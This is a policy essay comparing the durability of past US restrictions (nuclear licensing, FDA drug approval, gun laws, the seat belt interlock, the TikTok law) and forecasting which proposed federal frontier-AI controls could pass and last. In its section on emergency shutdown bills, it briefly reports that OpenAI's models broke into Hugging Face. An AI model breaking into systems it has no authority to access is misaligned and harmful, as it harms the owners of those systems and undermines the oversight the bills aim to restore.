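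Secrecy didn't preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long. Spies had already passed bomb designs to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By 1954, Britain and the Soviet Union were also building power reactors, and American companies wanted to enter the business. Congress rewrote the law that year, by 231 votes to 154 in the House and 57 to 28 in the Senate, after a fight over whether private utilities should profit from taxpayer-funded research. Companies could now build and run reactors with a federal licence, though the government continued to own the fuel until 1964. The licensing requirement has lasted more than seventy years, compared with eight for the earlier requirement that the government own all reactors.

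Critics said the Atomic Energy Commission was too close to the industry it regulated. Congress replaced it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975.

The government has found it much harder to control information. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources. The government sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the government could censor such an article. The Restricted Data rules are still law, but officials can inspect a reactor far more easily than they can suppress an idea that several people can work out.

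### Drug approval

Since 1938, drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Congress passed that requirement after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. But under the 1938 law, a company could go ahead if the FDA didn't object to its application in time.

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought drugs cost too much. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that his bill was losing momentum in July 1962 when he alerted the press to thalidomide. European doctors had given this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a physician at the FDA, had kept it off the American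 market by repeatedly asking its distributor for more evidence. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* (2024) describes how her decision won public support for stronger regulation.

While its application for thalidomide was pending, the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 American patients in loosely supervised trials. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the FDA found 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously, according to the FDA's history, and they became law on October 10, 1962.

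The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Congress dropped the price controls that had been Kefauver's original purpose. Thalidomide's danger had nothing to do with prices or with whether the drug worked, and the old law had already kept it from going on general sale. But the scandal had created support for stricter drug rules in general, and Kefauver's bill was the one available.

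According to Tantibanchachai, approvals of new single drugs fell by about two thirds under the new system, from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade. Critics blamed the amendments for higher prices and lost medicines. It is unclear from these figures how many of the missing drugs would have been useful, and introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. But critics have made this argument for more than sixty years without persuading Congress to abolish drug approval.

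The FDA's drug licensing system has lasted largely intact, although its critics have won concessions for seriously ill patients. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients who couldn't wait for long trials protested against the FDA, and the agency created faster routes to approval. In 2018 Congress passed a "right to try" law based on a model from the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group that had already won similar laws in about 40 states. The law lets patients with a life-threatening illness and no other options ask a company for a drug that has passed only the first stage of human testing, without the FDA's permission. It has had little effect, partly because companies can refuse and partly because the FDA was already approving about 99 percent of such requests under an older programme.

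The drug industry itself now has reasons to keep the FDA. Approval reassures doctors and insurers, and it keeps out cheaper products with weaker evidence. Since 1992, drug companies have also paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers in return for faster decisions.

### Machine guns and assault weapons

Congress first restricted machine guns in 1934, after years of gang violence that included the St. Valentine's Day Massacre in Chicago. The National Firearms Act put a $200 tax (more than $4,500 today) on making or transferring one and required owners to register their guns. ATF, the federal firearms agency, acknowledges in *National Firearms Act* that the tax was meant to discourage or stop sales, not to raise money. The original bill also covered pistols and revolvers, which far more people owned, but Congress removed them before passing it.

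In 1968, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Haynes v. United States* made the National Firearms Act "virtually unenforceable", according to ATF. Federal officials could pass registration records to the states, so a person who registered an illegal gun was in effect confessing to a crime. The Court held that this violated the right against self-incrimination. Congress fixed the problem nine months later in a broader gun law, passed after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy.

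In 1986, Congress banned civilians from acquiring any machine gun made after May 19 of that year. The ban was an amendment to a bill that gun owners' groups badly wanted because it loosened other rules. People who already had registered machine guns could keep or sell them. Because the supply can't grow, collectors now pay tens of thousands of dollars for these guns, which gives existing owners a financial reason to like the ban. Federal regulations still restrict newer machine guns to government use. When a Republican Congress cut the $200 tax on silencers and short-barrelled rifles to zero in 2025, it kept the tax on machine guns.

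The 1994 ban on assault weapons, by contrast, had a ten-year limit. Congress passed it after several mass shootings. It covered the manufacture and sale of semi-automatic rifles with certain military features and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Existing guns were exempt here too. Manufacturers quickly removed features such as bayonet mounts and sold almost identical rifles. In 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate didn't take up the bill, and President Clinton would have vetoed it.

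Eight years later, opponents no longer needed a repeal because the ban was due to expire. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another bill, but then rejected the bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one, and the ban expired on September 13. Without the time limit, opponents would have had to get a repeal past a president and a majority of senators who were on record in favour of the ban.

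Opponents of gun control can also weaken permanent laws without repealing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms* lists limits Congress has placed since 1996 on agency spending for firearms regulation. Many gun owners resist even modest rules because they expect stricter ones to follow, and *Gun Legislation in the 109th Congress* (Krouse, 2006) reports that some advocates did want a near-total ban on handguns outside the police. Technology is also making enforcement harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Firearms Laws* lists 3D-printed and untraceable guns among the problems that recent bills have tried to address.

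### The seat belt interlock

In the early 1970s, most American drivers didn't wear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted carmakers to install air bags or other automatic protection, but technical and political problems delayed them. As a temporary measure, the agency required new cars from August 15, 1973 to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the driver and front passenger had buckled up.

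The interlock raised belt use at first. Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a study of 19 cities in which belt use was about 67 percent in 1974 cars with interlocks and 28 percent in 1973 cars with only a light and buzzer. The rate then fell as drivers learned to disconnect the system. NHTSA might have expected this, since its one earlier study found that a third of people who had driven rental cars with belt reminders or interlocks would disconnect such a system in their own cars. The Board blames some of the public's hostility on the rapid introduction and lack of proper trials.

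Motorists complained so much that members of Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor, according to Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, Time reported in *A No to Belts and Bags* (1974). It did so even though safety advocates estimated that interlocks could save 10,000 lives a year, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

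President Ford signed the repeal of the interlock rule in late October 1974, about 14 months after it took effect. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) praised the interlock's aim but called it "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". The law he signed, U.S. Congress's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), also prohibited NHTSA from ever requiring an interlock or a continuous buzzer, let dealers disconnect existing ones, and gave Congress a chance to block a future air bag rule. An unpopular rule can therefore leave a regulator with less power than it had before.

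The same law strengthened NHTSA's recall powers by requiring manufacturers to fix dangerous defects for free. Mashaw and Harfst think this reflects a lasting feature of American legal culture, which resists rules that constrain people in advance but accepts penalties and repairs afterwards. Over the following decade, NHTSA largely gave up ambitious new standards in favour of recalls, although vehicle defects cause only a small share of accidents.

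Drug approval is a counterexample to that theory. It is one of the strictest advance controls in American law, yet it has lasted much longer than the interlock. Patients rarely notice when the FDA refuses a drug they have never heard of, whereas the interlock reminded drivers of the government every time they started the car.

### TikTok

In April 2024, Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the video app banned from app stores. Members feared that China's government could use the app to spy on Americans or spread propaganda. The law passed as part of a foreign aid package, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) reports that the Biden administration said it wouldn't enforce the law during its last days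 in office, even though the Court had just accepted its national security argument.

Trump had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020, but he had since gained a large following on the app and promised to save it. On his first day in office he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept extending the delay, though Congress had allowed only one extension of up to 90 days under specific conditions. The law punished the companies that distributed or hosted the app, not the people who used it, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. For all of TikTok's 170 million American users, that could come to

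$$170{,}000{,}000 \times \$5{,}000 = \$850 \text{ billion}$$

Apple and Google initially kept TikTok out of their stores. They restored it in February 2025 after the attorney general assured them that they wouldn't face penalties. TikTok was still widely available in November, as Techdirt complained in *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025).

TikTok signed a deal in December 2025 to put its American business into a joint venture whose investors include Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX (NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025)). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit on foreign ownership. The threat of a ban produced a sale, but about a year late and to buyers that suited the president. Users kept the same app throughout (Techdirt's *tiktok ban*).

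Even a separate ban on TikTok on government devices has weakened. Officials concluded in July that it no longer applies because TikTok's ownership changed, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). Techdirt opposed the original ban and thinks the security fears were never sincere. Another possibility is that members of Congress were sincere in 2024 but few wanted to fight a president to take away an app used by half the country. Public support for a ban had fallen from 50 percent in March 2023 to 32 percent in mid-2024 in Pew Research Center surveys.

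### Comparing the cases

The table treats machine guns and assault weapons separately because Congress used similar rules for both and got different results.

| Factor | Atomic energy | Drug approval | Machine guns | Assault weapons ban | Seat belt interlock | TikTok law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People directly restricted | Few | Drug companies | Few | Millions of possible buyers | Every buyer of a new car | Few companies, but 170 million users affected |
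| Took away what people already had | No | Some older drugs | No | No | No, but disrupted a daily habit | Yes, if enforced |
| Visible harm beforehand | Bombed cities | Deaths and birth defects | Gang shootings | Mass shootings | Many deaths, but familiar ones | Mostly a fear |
| Standing agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No agency of its own |
| Organised group that gained | Reactor companies, after 1954 | Established drug companies | Owners of older guns | Some police groups | Weak | None, until investors joined |
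| Sunset clause | No | No | No | Ten years | No | No |
| Depended on one president | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fate | Lasted, with ownership loosened | Lasted, with exceptions | Lasted | Expired in 2004 | Repealed in 14 months | Unenforced for a year, then a partial sale |

The restrictions that lasted differ most clearly from those that didn't in how many people felt them. All three controls that lasted fell mainly on companies or small groups. The interlock rule and the TikTok ban also applied to companies, but they affected huge numbers of ordinary customers, who would have noticed them immediately. These people had no other reason to organise politically, but they could write to Congress or punish a president.

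Exempting existing owners from a restriction lowers opposition but doesn't guarantee that the restriction will last. The machine gun freeze and the assault weapons ban both spared existing owners, and only the freeze is still in force. The most obvious difference is that the ban had a sunset clause, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, had to get a new bill past every veto point. But assault weapons were also much more popular than machine guns, so even a permanent ban would have faced constant attempts at repeal.

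Standing agencies helped the drug and nuclear rules adapt, but the assault weapons ban and the seat belt interlock didn't last even though ATF and NHTSA administered them. Agencies seem to matter most when regulated companies come to depend on their decisions, as drug companies do. This fits Patashnik's view that lasting reforms give some group a stake in keeping them. Visible harm doesn't reliably predict whether a restriction will last either, because it preceded the interlock and the assault weapons ban as well as the controls that survived.

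The TikTok case suggests that a large majority in Congress isn't enough to make a restriction last when enforcement depends on the president. Congress left the attorney general to enforce the penalties, and nobody else could easily force him to act. A law that courts, states or private citizens could enforce would have been harder for a president to ignore.

### Rules that restricted almost everyone

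Some rules that affect many people have lasted, including the laws that require people to wear seat belts. New York passed the first of these in 1984, ten years after the interlock's repeal. By 1992, 42 states and the District of Columbia had one, and belt use had risen from 14 percent to 62 percent. Today every state except New Hampshire requires adults to wear belts.

A powerful industry wanted state seat belt laws. In 1984, the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to start installing automatic protection, but said it would drop the requirement if states covering two thirds of the population passed belt laws. The carmakers lobbied heavily for these laws. Their campaign fell short of the target, so they had to install automatic protection anyway, but the belt laws they had promoted remained.

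Belt laws were also easier to tolerate than an interlock because drivers who objected could ignore them and take the risk. Most states at first let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, and the fines were small. Similarly, the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour lasted from 1974 to 1995 on many roads partly because so many drivers broke it. But a rule that lasts because people can ignore it is less useful for preventing a catastrophe than for saving fuel, since a single violation may cause the catastrophe.

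The counterexamples suggest that a restriction many people feel can last if an organised group wants it and it either arrives gradually or leaves some room for disobedience. It is much less likely to last when every user feels it at once and no strong group defends it.

A 2021 law directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects drunk or otherwise impaired drivers, and the requirement is still disputed. Opponents, who call it a "kill switch", resemble the interlock's critics, but Mothers Against Drunk Driving has defended the rule with determination. In January 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block the rule's funding, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* attributes the margin partly to the group's 15-year campaign.

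The defenders lost the next vote in June, when the House Appropriations Committee backed a similar funding ban by 33 to 26. One of the ban's three sponsors was a Democrat (Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). The committee then approved the whole spending bill by 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). Officials were still developing the rule, so the opposition had formed before any driver encountered it.

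### How much five cases can prove

These cases can't establish a general law of politics. If each of the seven factors is either present or absent, there are $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations, and the table covers at most six, so many different explanations would fit the outcomes. The outcomes were also known before anyone chose the cases or judged which factors were present, which makes it easy to find a pattern that wouldn't hold elsewhere. Someone could reasonably count the TikTok law as a success, for example, because ByteDance finally sold most of the business.

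The cases are more useful for disproving simple claims than for proving them. Drug approval shows that Americans will accept strict licensing of a valuable technology. The assault weapons ban shows that majority support in the Senate isn't enough to preserve a law, and the seat belt interlock shows that saving lives isn't enough either. The encryption controls of the 1990s fit the narrower claim reasonably well, because they affected products that millions of people were starting to use and no industry defended the controls.

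### Does a new law need an accident?

Disasters led Congress to pass the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, each of which gave officials a power that Congress had been slow to grant. But new restrictions don't always require a disaster. Congress controlled atomic energy after seeing the bomb work as intended, banned new machine guns through an amendment to an unrelated bargain, and passed the TikTok law mainly because of what China might do. The chip export controls also began without an accident. In the last two cases, fear of a foreign rival created much of the pressure to act that an accident might have created.

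The number of victims doesn't reliably predict whether an accident will change the law. Thalidomide had 17 known American cases and helped produce a unanimous vote in Congress. Congress ended the seat-belt interlock requirement in 1974, even though more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before. People were used to car crashes and usually blamed drivers. Thalidomide was new, its victims were babies, and the public could blame a particular company. Most of the harm from thalidomide happened abroad, so a disaster in another country can be enough to change the law if Americans think they narrowly escaped it.

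An accident doesn't determine what the new law will require. Kefauver had a bill ready in 1962, and Congress used the thalidomide scandal to pass requirements that had little to do with the drug. Advocates who wait for a disaster before drafting a bill may find that someone else's is ready first. An agency that already has broad powers may not need a new law. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements through the licensing system that Congress had created 25 years earlier.

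Laws passed after accidents and shootings have a mixed record. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the main gun law of 1968 lasted, but the assault weapons ban expired. In 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people in one night using rifles with bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The first Trump administration then banned bump stocks by reinterpreting the National Firearms Act of 1934, and told owners to destroy or surrender them. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024, ruling that the act didn't cover the devices. Congress could have banned them by statute in the months after the shooting, when even the National Rifle Association was calling for some restriction, but the administration's decision to act on its own reduced the pressure on Congress.

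## Which forms of frontier AI control could last, and which would provoke backlash?

Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill ready when thalidomide became a scandal in 1962. Members of Congress now have bills ready for most forms of frontier AI control, from publishing safety plans to banning superintelligence, but few have come to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

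The percentages in the table are judgements based on the polls, votes and precedents, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. Enactment means a binding federal law by January 20, 2029, when the next president takes office. A law lasts if it is still in force and enforced five years after it passes.

| Form of control | Chance of enactment | Chance of lasting, if enacted | Confidence |
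|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, incident reports and audits | 55% | 80% | Moderate |
| Required testing, with no power to refuse release | 25% | 65% | Moderate |
| Emergency orders with time limits and court review | 25% | 65% | Low |
| New federal liability for AI developers | 10% | 70% | Moderate |
| Licensing | 2% | 45% | High on enactment, low on lasting |
| Limits on open-weight release | 2% | 25% | High on enactment, moderate on lasting |
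| Cap on training compute | 1% | 30% | High on enactment, low on lasting |
| Moratorium, or ban on superintelligence | 1% | 20% | High on enactment, moderate on lasting |
| Public ownership of half of the largest AI companies | Under 1% | 40% | High on enactment, low on lasting |

### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

Three states already have disclosure laws for frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers must publish how they manage serious risks and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also requires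 third-party audits. Its disclosure duties begin in January 2027.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, counts three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The duties increase with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

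| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pass through a yearly independent audit |
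| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed private verifier to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. Ordinary users would not have to do anything. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsors the bill, says it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

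The most likely objection is to preemption. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" and that his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also describes opposition from industry and labour groups.

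Seven weeks later, the sponsors returned with a shorter bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of the draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties, but only in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would still displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It also omits protections for employees who report safety problems, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's main provisions.

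Preemption loses the bill Democratic votes in the Senate, but Trump may not sign the bill without it. The White House argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But the administration also needs Democratic support to get preemption, so each side has something the other wants. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws will take a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved.

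Colorado's experience suggests that a narrow AI law would last longer than a broad one. The state's 2024 AI Act put duties on businesses that used AI for important decisions about jobs, loans and housing, so many companies had reason to object. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that dropped the required risk management programmes. California's SB 53 covers far fewer companies, and it took effect on schedule. The closest federal precedent, the wiretap law for phone companies (CALEA), is still in force.

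The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would protect small developers but could weaken the law over time. Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets them only raise the numbers. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that sits at the threshold today with

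$$\frac{10^{26}}{2^3} = 1.25 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, and wouldn't have to report anything. This answers the libertarian fear that regulators will keep extending their reach, since Congress would have to vote before the law covered smaller training runs. It also means that the law could gradually stop covering dangerous models.

Congress is slightly more likely than not to pass a law of this type before 2029. On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged House leaders to take up AI safety bills immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If enacted, the law would probably last, because the largest developers already comply with similar rules in California. A hostile commerce secretary is a greater danger to it than repeal, because the Commerce Department would both write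 the rules and license the verifiers.

### Required testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, model weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company that refused couldn't release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill has sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor.

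A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the job of checking AI models to the National Security Agency. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on September 18, 2026. As Mills describes it, developers would have to give the agency full access before release, so that it could check whether a model would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Fifteen days earlier, according to Common Dreams, the same two members had introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents. The two bills are compatible, but the security bill is much stricter. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development in the days between the two introductions.

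Some critics expect required testing to turn into licensing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. Drug regulation did grow stricter in this way, but only after 24 years and a scandal.

Other critics worry that the tests would do too little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government's testers can't block a model and developers may release it if the testers miss their deadline. The strength of the requirement therefore depends on the agency's staffing. The government might manage the work with about five leading developers, but a president could make the law meaningless by cutting the testers' budget.

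Required testing would delay new models by some weeks, but users would keep the models they already had, so a popular backlash is unlikely. The biggest obstacle is Trump, whose June order ruled out mandatory preclearance in its section on frontier models. However, several companies already give his officials early access, so a law would mainly make an existing practice mandatory.

Congress could make testing mandatory in two steps, first by making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent and then by requiring companies to submit to its tests. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre would then have its own staff and budget before Congress had to decide on mandatory testing. Congress has perhaps a one in four chance of completing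 both steps before 2029. The defence bill is the best route, because tests of whether AI models can help with weapons are easy to present as military policy.

### Emergency orders and shutdown powers

Two House bills would let the government stop a dangerous model. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The act would require developers to be able to cut off users or shut a model down completely, and it would let the Homeland Security Department order them to slow, limit, suspend or stop a model, depending on the danger (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

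The Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Disobeying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. Several AI safety groups support the bill, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power with more limits. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days if a model appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

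The same section would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce Secretary Lutnick followed no such procedure when he sent Anthropic a private letter in June. Under the bill, an official could still try to cite another ground, such as foreign espionage, but would find it harder to use a vague safety warning. The section could therefore appeal to people who distrust government power, because officials' current power to restrict models has few clear limits.

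Shutdown orders would affect ordinary users more suddenly than any other control on this list except a ban. A long shutdown of a popular model would anger many of them, especially if officials kept the evidence secret. The closest durable precedent is the government's power to order recalls of dangerous cars, but a recall usually ends with a repaired car, while a shutdown might leave users without a working model. A shutdown order also couldn't reach copies of an open-weight model on private machines.

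Emergency powers probably have the best chance of passing as part of a disclosure law, where few voters would notice them. But negotiators could drop them in return for Republican votes, so they are about half as likely to pass as disclosure rules. If Congress enacts them, whether they last will depend on the first order issued under them. The powers would gain defenders if that order clearly stopped an attack, but both parties could turn against them if it looked like a political favour to a rival company.

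### Liability

Americans can already sue AI companies under ordinary state law, so a developer could face liability for a catastrophe even if Congress did nothing. Federal bills would make such claims easier. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when a defective one injures them. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, proposed in March 2026, would also set new liability standards and require third-party audits. Neither bill would impose requirements on ordinary users, though companies might refuse more requests or raise prices to pay for insurance.

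Business groups would object that lawyers will sue developers whenever a criminal has used a chatbot. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2005, when it gave the gun industry broad protection from lawsuits after cities sued gun makers over shootings. AI companies could ask for the same protection, and might get it as part of a deal on testing or disclosure. Backlash against liability is therefore likely to consist of lobbying for immunity, with little public anger on either side.

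Congress reached a compromise on nuclear liability that has lasted. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for accident victims, but caps their liability. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. A similar law for AI would make victims more likely to be paid if an accident bankrupted the developer, but the cap would also give developers less reason to be careful.

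A new federal liability law is unlikely before 2029, since it would need Trump's signature and votes from Republicans willing to oppose business groups. If it passed, it would have a good chance of lasting, because trial lawyers would defend it and the courts would enforce it without help from the president.

### Limits on open-weight release

None of the leading bills would ban open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could still publish the weights after reporting on the risk. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using open-weight models developed in China, but it would not restrict anyone else.

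A real ban would anger researchers, small companies and hobbyists, who could argue that Chinese models are available as substitutes and that the ban violates the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the 1990s limits on encryption exports, which failed even though most Americans had never tried to export a program. A ban on only future models would let people keep the models they already use but stop them from getting better ones.

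Congress is very unlikely to pass a general ban, and courts or widespread disobedience would probably weaken one that did pass. The limit on federal purchases has much better prospects, because it targets China and costs American developers nothing. Even a narrow rule can lapse, though. The ban on TikTok on government devices was weakened, although the app had changed owners by then.

### Caps on training compute

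Members of Congress use compute thresholds to decide which companies must report or undergo audits, but they have not yet put much effort into a fixed limit on how much compute a company may use. A cap of, say, 10<sup>27</sup> operations would stop every American developer at the same point, while foreign developers could continue. Users would notice only gradually, as new models improved more slowly.

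The industry would object to a federal limit on the amount of ordinary commercial computing by arguing that China would catch up, and even developers that disagree about testing might unite behind that argument. Such a limit has no close precedent. The national speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a loose precedent, but drivers could easily break it.

Local governments have had more success in limiting compute than Congress has. On June 2, 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres, probably the first permanent ban to pass by ballot initiative, according to Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. But such bans only limit where companies build, and companies can still use all the compute they have elsewhere. A federal cap on compute has almost no chance before 2029 unless China agrees to one too. An agreement between the two countries would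 remove the best argument against the cap, and chip tracking would help enforce the agreement.

### A moratorium or a ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further than any other members of Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve it.

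The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each previously said they would stop or delay development if they couldn't make it safe. This is an effective reply to companies that call a pause extreme, but it doesn't answer the senators who fear that China would keep going.

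The bill's definition of superintelligence creates another political problem. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people use the word for AI far beyond human ability. A regulator or a court could decide that models already on sale meet the bill's definition, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. A law that sounds like a ban on a future technology could then take away a tool people use every day, as the TikTok law threatened to do.

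The pause also has no fixed end, so its durability would depend on one person, the president, more than any other proposal's would. A president could prolong it by being slow to set up the agency, or end it by having officials rush out weak rules.

A moratorium has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029, and the interlock is the best guide to what would follow if it did. Users would feel the loss quickly and see no benefit, and every frontier developer would fund a campaign to repeal it. A ban limited to AI well beyond human ability would last longer, because it would affect nobody at first. Serious pressure to repeal it would come only once a company was close to building such a system, when repeal would be enormously profitable.

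### Public ownership

Sen. Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would give the public a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in company stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block harmful decisions, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

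Ordinary people would get money. If the fund were worth $7 trillion and paid out 5 percent a year to about 340 million Americans, each would receive

$$\frac{\$7 \text{ trillion} \times 0.05}{340 \text{ million}} \approx \$1{,}030$$

The estimate depends on current share prices, which would probably fall as soon as investors expected the bill to pass.

Shareholders would describe the tax as confiscation and sue. They could argue that it takes property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Congress might avoid a filibuster by passing the tax through the budget process, but Senate rules would probably keep the commission's powers out of such a bill. The government would then have the shares but little control over safety.

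The nearest American precedent for public ownership of a technology is the government's ownership of nuclear reactors, which lasted eight years. Alaska's oil fund is a better precedent for sharing the money with the public. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and politicians who try to cut the dividend suffer for it. Sanders's plan is the least likely on the list to pass, but it could be hard to undo once people started receiving payments. It might also make the public less willing to slow AI down, because safety rules that hurt the companies would shrink the dividend.

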